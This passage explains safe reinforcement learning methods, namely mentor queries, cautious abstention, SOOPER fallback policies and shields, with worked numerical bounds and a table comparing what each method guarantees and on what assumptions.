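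They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One example is rules with a single cut-off, provided that inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few values. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action, then looks for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks at random to train the learning algorithm.

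The learning algorithm limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each difference adds. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 version sets the threshold to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. With n = 1, T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes that each add at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is at most about 3 per cent, and the agent asks the mentor about 32,000 times. Longer runs use a stricter threshold, so the total added risk tends to zero as T grows.

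The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with traps and no resets. The 2025 paper proves that it can. A small chance of reaching a worse state can reduce reward on every later step, so the proof multiplies the total added risk by about T. Regret and queries then both grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants, logarithms and the spread of the states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and each follow their own path, so an agent that enters a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. The mentor can be imperfect, but the guarantee is only that the agent does nearly as well.

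The bound becomes almost useless as the number of dimensions grows, because the agent needs examples from throughout the state space.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a query, T = 1,000,000 | Steps needed to reduce that share to 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 53 per cent | 10²² |
| 100 | 93 per cent | 10²⁰² |

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure distances between states perfectly.

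A misleading measure of distance can make the agent act when it should ask. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where the risk of cancer might jump once a spot exceeds 3 mm. If the agent's description of a spot records only its size, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look nearly the same. An agent that had asked about the smaller spot could then apply the mentor's answer to the larger one and miss the cancer. A better description would place the two spots far apart, but someone has to provide it or the agent has to learn it.

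### Doing nothing far from familiar inputs

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. The algorithm in *Learning When Not to Learn* needs no mentor, only the choice described earlier between abstaining for a reward of 0 and committing to a policy that works well at the origin.

The agent always abstains when an input is farther than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside that distance into cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average reward for each cube. It commits unless

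average reward + margin for noise + L√n × side length < 0,

and once this holds, it abstains in that cube permanently. The agent is therefore optimistic in familiar territory and refuses to experiment elsewhere. Because the reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most L per unit of distance, the worst possible loss is limited to roughly L ln T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 14.

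The agent returns to bad places inside this region. In one dimension, with noise of 1 and the usual constant for the margin, it commits about five times in a cube where the average reward is −5, and about 115 times where it is −1. Liaw and Plaut regard such losses as bad but not catastrophic, so their guarantee covers total reward rather than whether the agent returns to bad places.

The expected regret is at most of the order of

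(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first part comes mainly from learning inside the region, and the second from opportunities the agent misses outside it. If the chance of a distance above d is 1/d, the second part is about 7 per cent of T after a million rounds and still nearly 4 per cent after a trillion.

The first part worsens quickly with dimension. If we ignore constant factors, T^((n+1)/(n+2)) is 1 per cent of a million rounds in one dimension and 32 per cent in ten. The logarithms make the first part much larger. With ten dimensions and L + σ² = 1, it gives no useful limit on regret until T exceeds about 10³⁸⁹, because until then it is at least T.

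Liaw and Plaut tested the cautious algorithm in one dimension for up to 500,000 rounds. When the reward for committing was 1 − |x| and extreme inputs were common, the cautious algorithm learned where to commit, while a standard optimistic algorithm had enormous regret. When extreme inputs were rare, the optimistic algorithm also did well. Caution therefore mattered most when the agent often met very unfamiliar inputs where losses could be huge.

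The theorem assumes that abstaining is always safe and that the designer knows L and the noise level. The first assumption can fail for a self-driving car on a motorway, which may crash if abstaining means switching off the controls. The algorithm would abstain in exactly the least familiar situations.

### A cautious policy that takes over

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, falls back on a complete policy rather than on doing nothing. Designers can train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data, and it can be slow or inefficient as long as it is safe.

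SOOPER's takeover rule, described earlier, compares the budget with the cost so far plus the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. Suppose the budget is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. If the cost so far is 0.3, the total is 0.8 and the agent can take the action. If the cost so far is 0.6, the total is 1.1 and the fallback takes over. (The algorithm also discounts later costs.) The agent can therefore visit places the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback could still bring it back without exceeding the budget.

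In the theorem, this estimate's penalty for model uncertainty can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, the penalty at each step is about 6,000 times the uncertainty. Even if the fallback's path had no other cost, it would stay within a discounted budget of 1 only if its average uncertainty were below two millionths.

In SOOPER's simulations, an episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. The agent therefore gains from avoiding a takeover only when it can earn more by itself. A bonus for model uncertainty encourages it to collect data that will allow more actions later.

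*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also proves that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, under assumptions about how regular the dynamics are. The agent needs a reset after each episode. The paper leaves to future work learning without resets and guarantees for particular states.

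In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback under altered dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five, and it earned about as much reward as, or more than, any other tested method that stayed within the limit. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the fallback's reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit. Like the SBSRL tests, these experiments measured average cost rather than rare catastrophes.

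The fallback has to be safe from any state in which it takes over, including states it would never have reached on its own. Suppose a simulator overestimates a car's tyre grip, and the initial model has the same error and no margin for it. The agent drives fast towards an obstacle 1.5 metres away because the model predicts that the fallback can stop within 1 metre. If the real stopping distance is 2 metres, the fallback will hit the obstacle even though it took over when the rule required.

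### Blocking actions with a supplied model

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks any that would break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The designer supplies both the rules and a simplified model of the environment. The module that removed fatal moves in Pommerman worked in a similar way.

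Suppose a robot on the island must never enter the water, and in the model a moving robot slides one extra cell before it stops. The shield has to stop the robot from moving towards the water while it still has room to slide, because blocking only the final step would be too late. A rule about one forbidden place can therefore make the shield block actions several steps away.

The shield depends on the rule, the model and what it can observe of the agent and environment, but not on how the agent learns, so, like the Blocker, it keeps working if the agent forgets a danger. In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also improved learning performance. Its main disadvantage is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that this is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state.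 At the junction, a shield can protect the agent only if the model already marks the unknown door as dangerous.

An incorrect model can allow the same catastrophe repeatedly. If wet ground makes the robot slide two cells instead of one, the shield may permit a move that ends in the water. The shield doesn't learn from the accident, so after a reset it permits that move again unless someone corrects the model.

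### Guarantees that rest on help

| Method | What is promised | How strongly | On what assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Value at least matches the mentor's from the agent's current position, and deferral tends to zero | In the limit, with probability 1 | The hypotheses include the true environment and mentor; safe exploration also requires the mentor to avoid traps |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Average regret from the start tends to zero, with few delegations | In expectation, as the horizon grows; the limit on delegations holds with high probability | The advisor never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally; a finite set of hypotheses includes the truth |
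| Asking for help, 2024 | Total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, tends to zero | In expectation, as the horizon grows | The mentor is safe, its policy is learnable, and the agent measures similarity correctly |
| Asking for help, 2025 | Average reward approaches the mentor's without resets, and the share of steps with queries tends to zero | In expectation, as the horizon grows; very slowly in many dimensions | As in the 2024 version, with similarity also applying to where actions lead |
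| Cautious abstention | Average regret tends to zero | In expectation, for any fixed distribution of inputs; very slowly in many dimensions | Abstaining is always safe, and rewards change no faster than a known rate |
| SOOPER | Expected cost stays within the limit in every episode | With probability at least 1 − δ | The fallback is safe wherever it takes over, the model's uncertainty is accurate, and episodes reset |
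| Shield | The agent never breaks the stated rule | At every step, if the assumption holds | The supplied model is correct about which actions are unsafe, and the rule covers the real danger |
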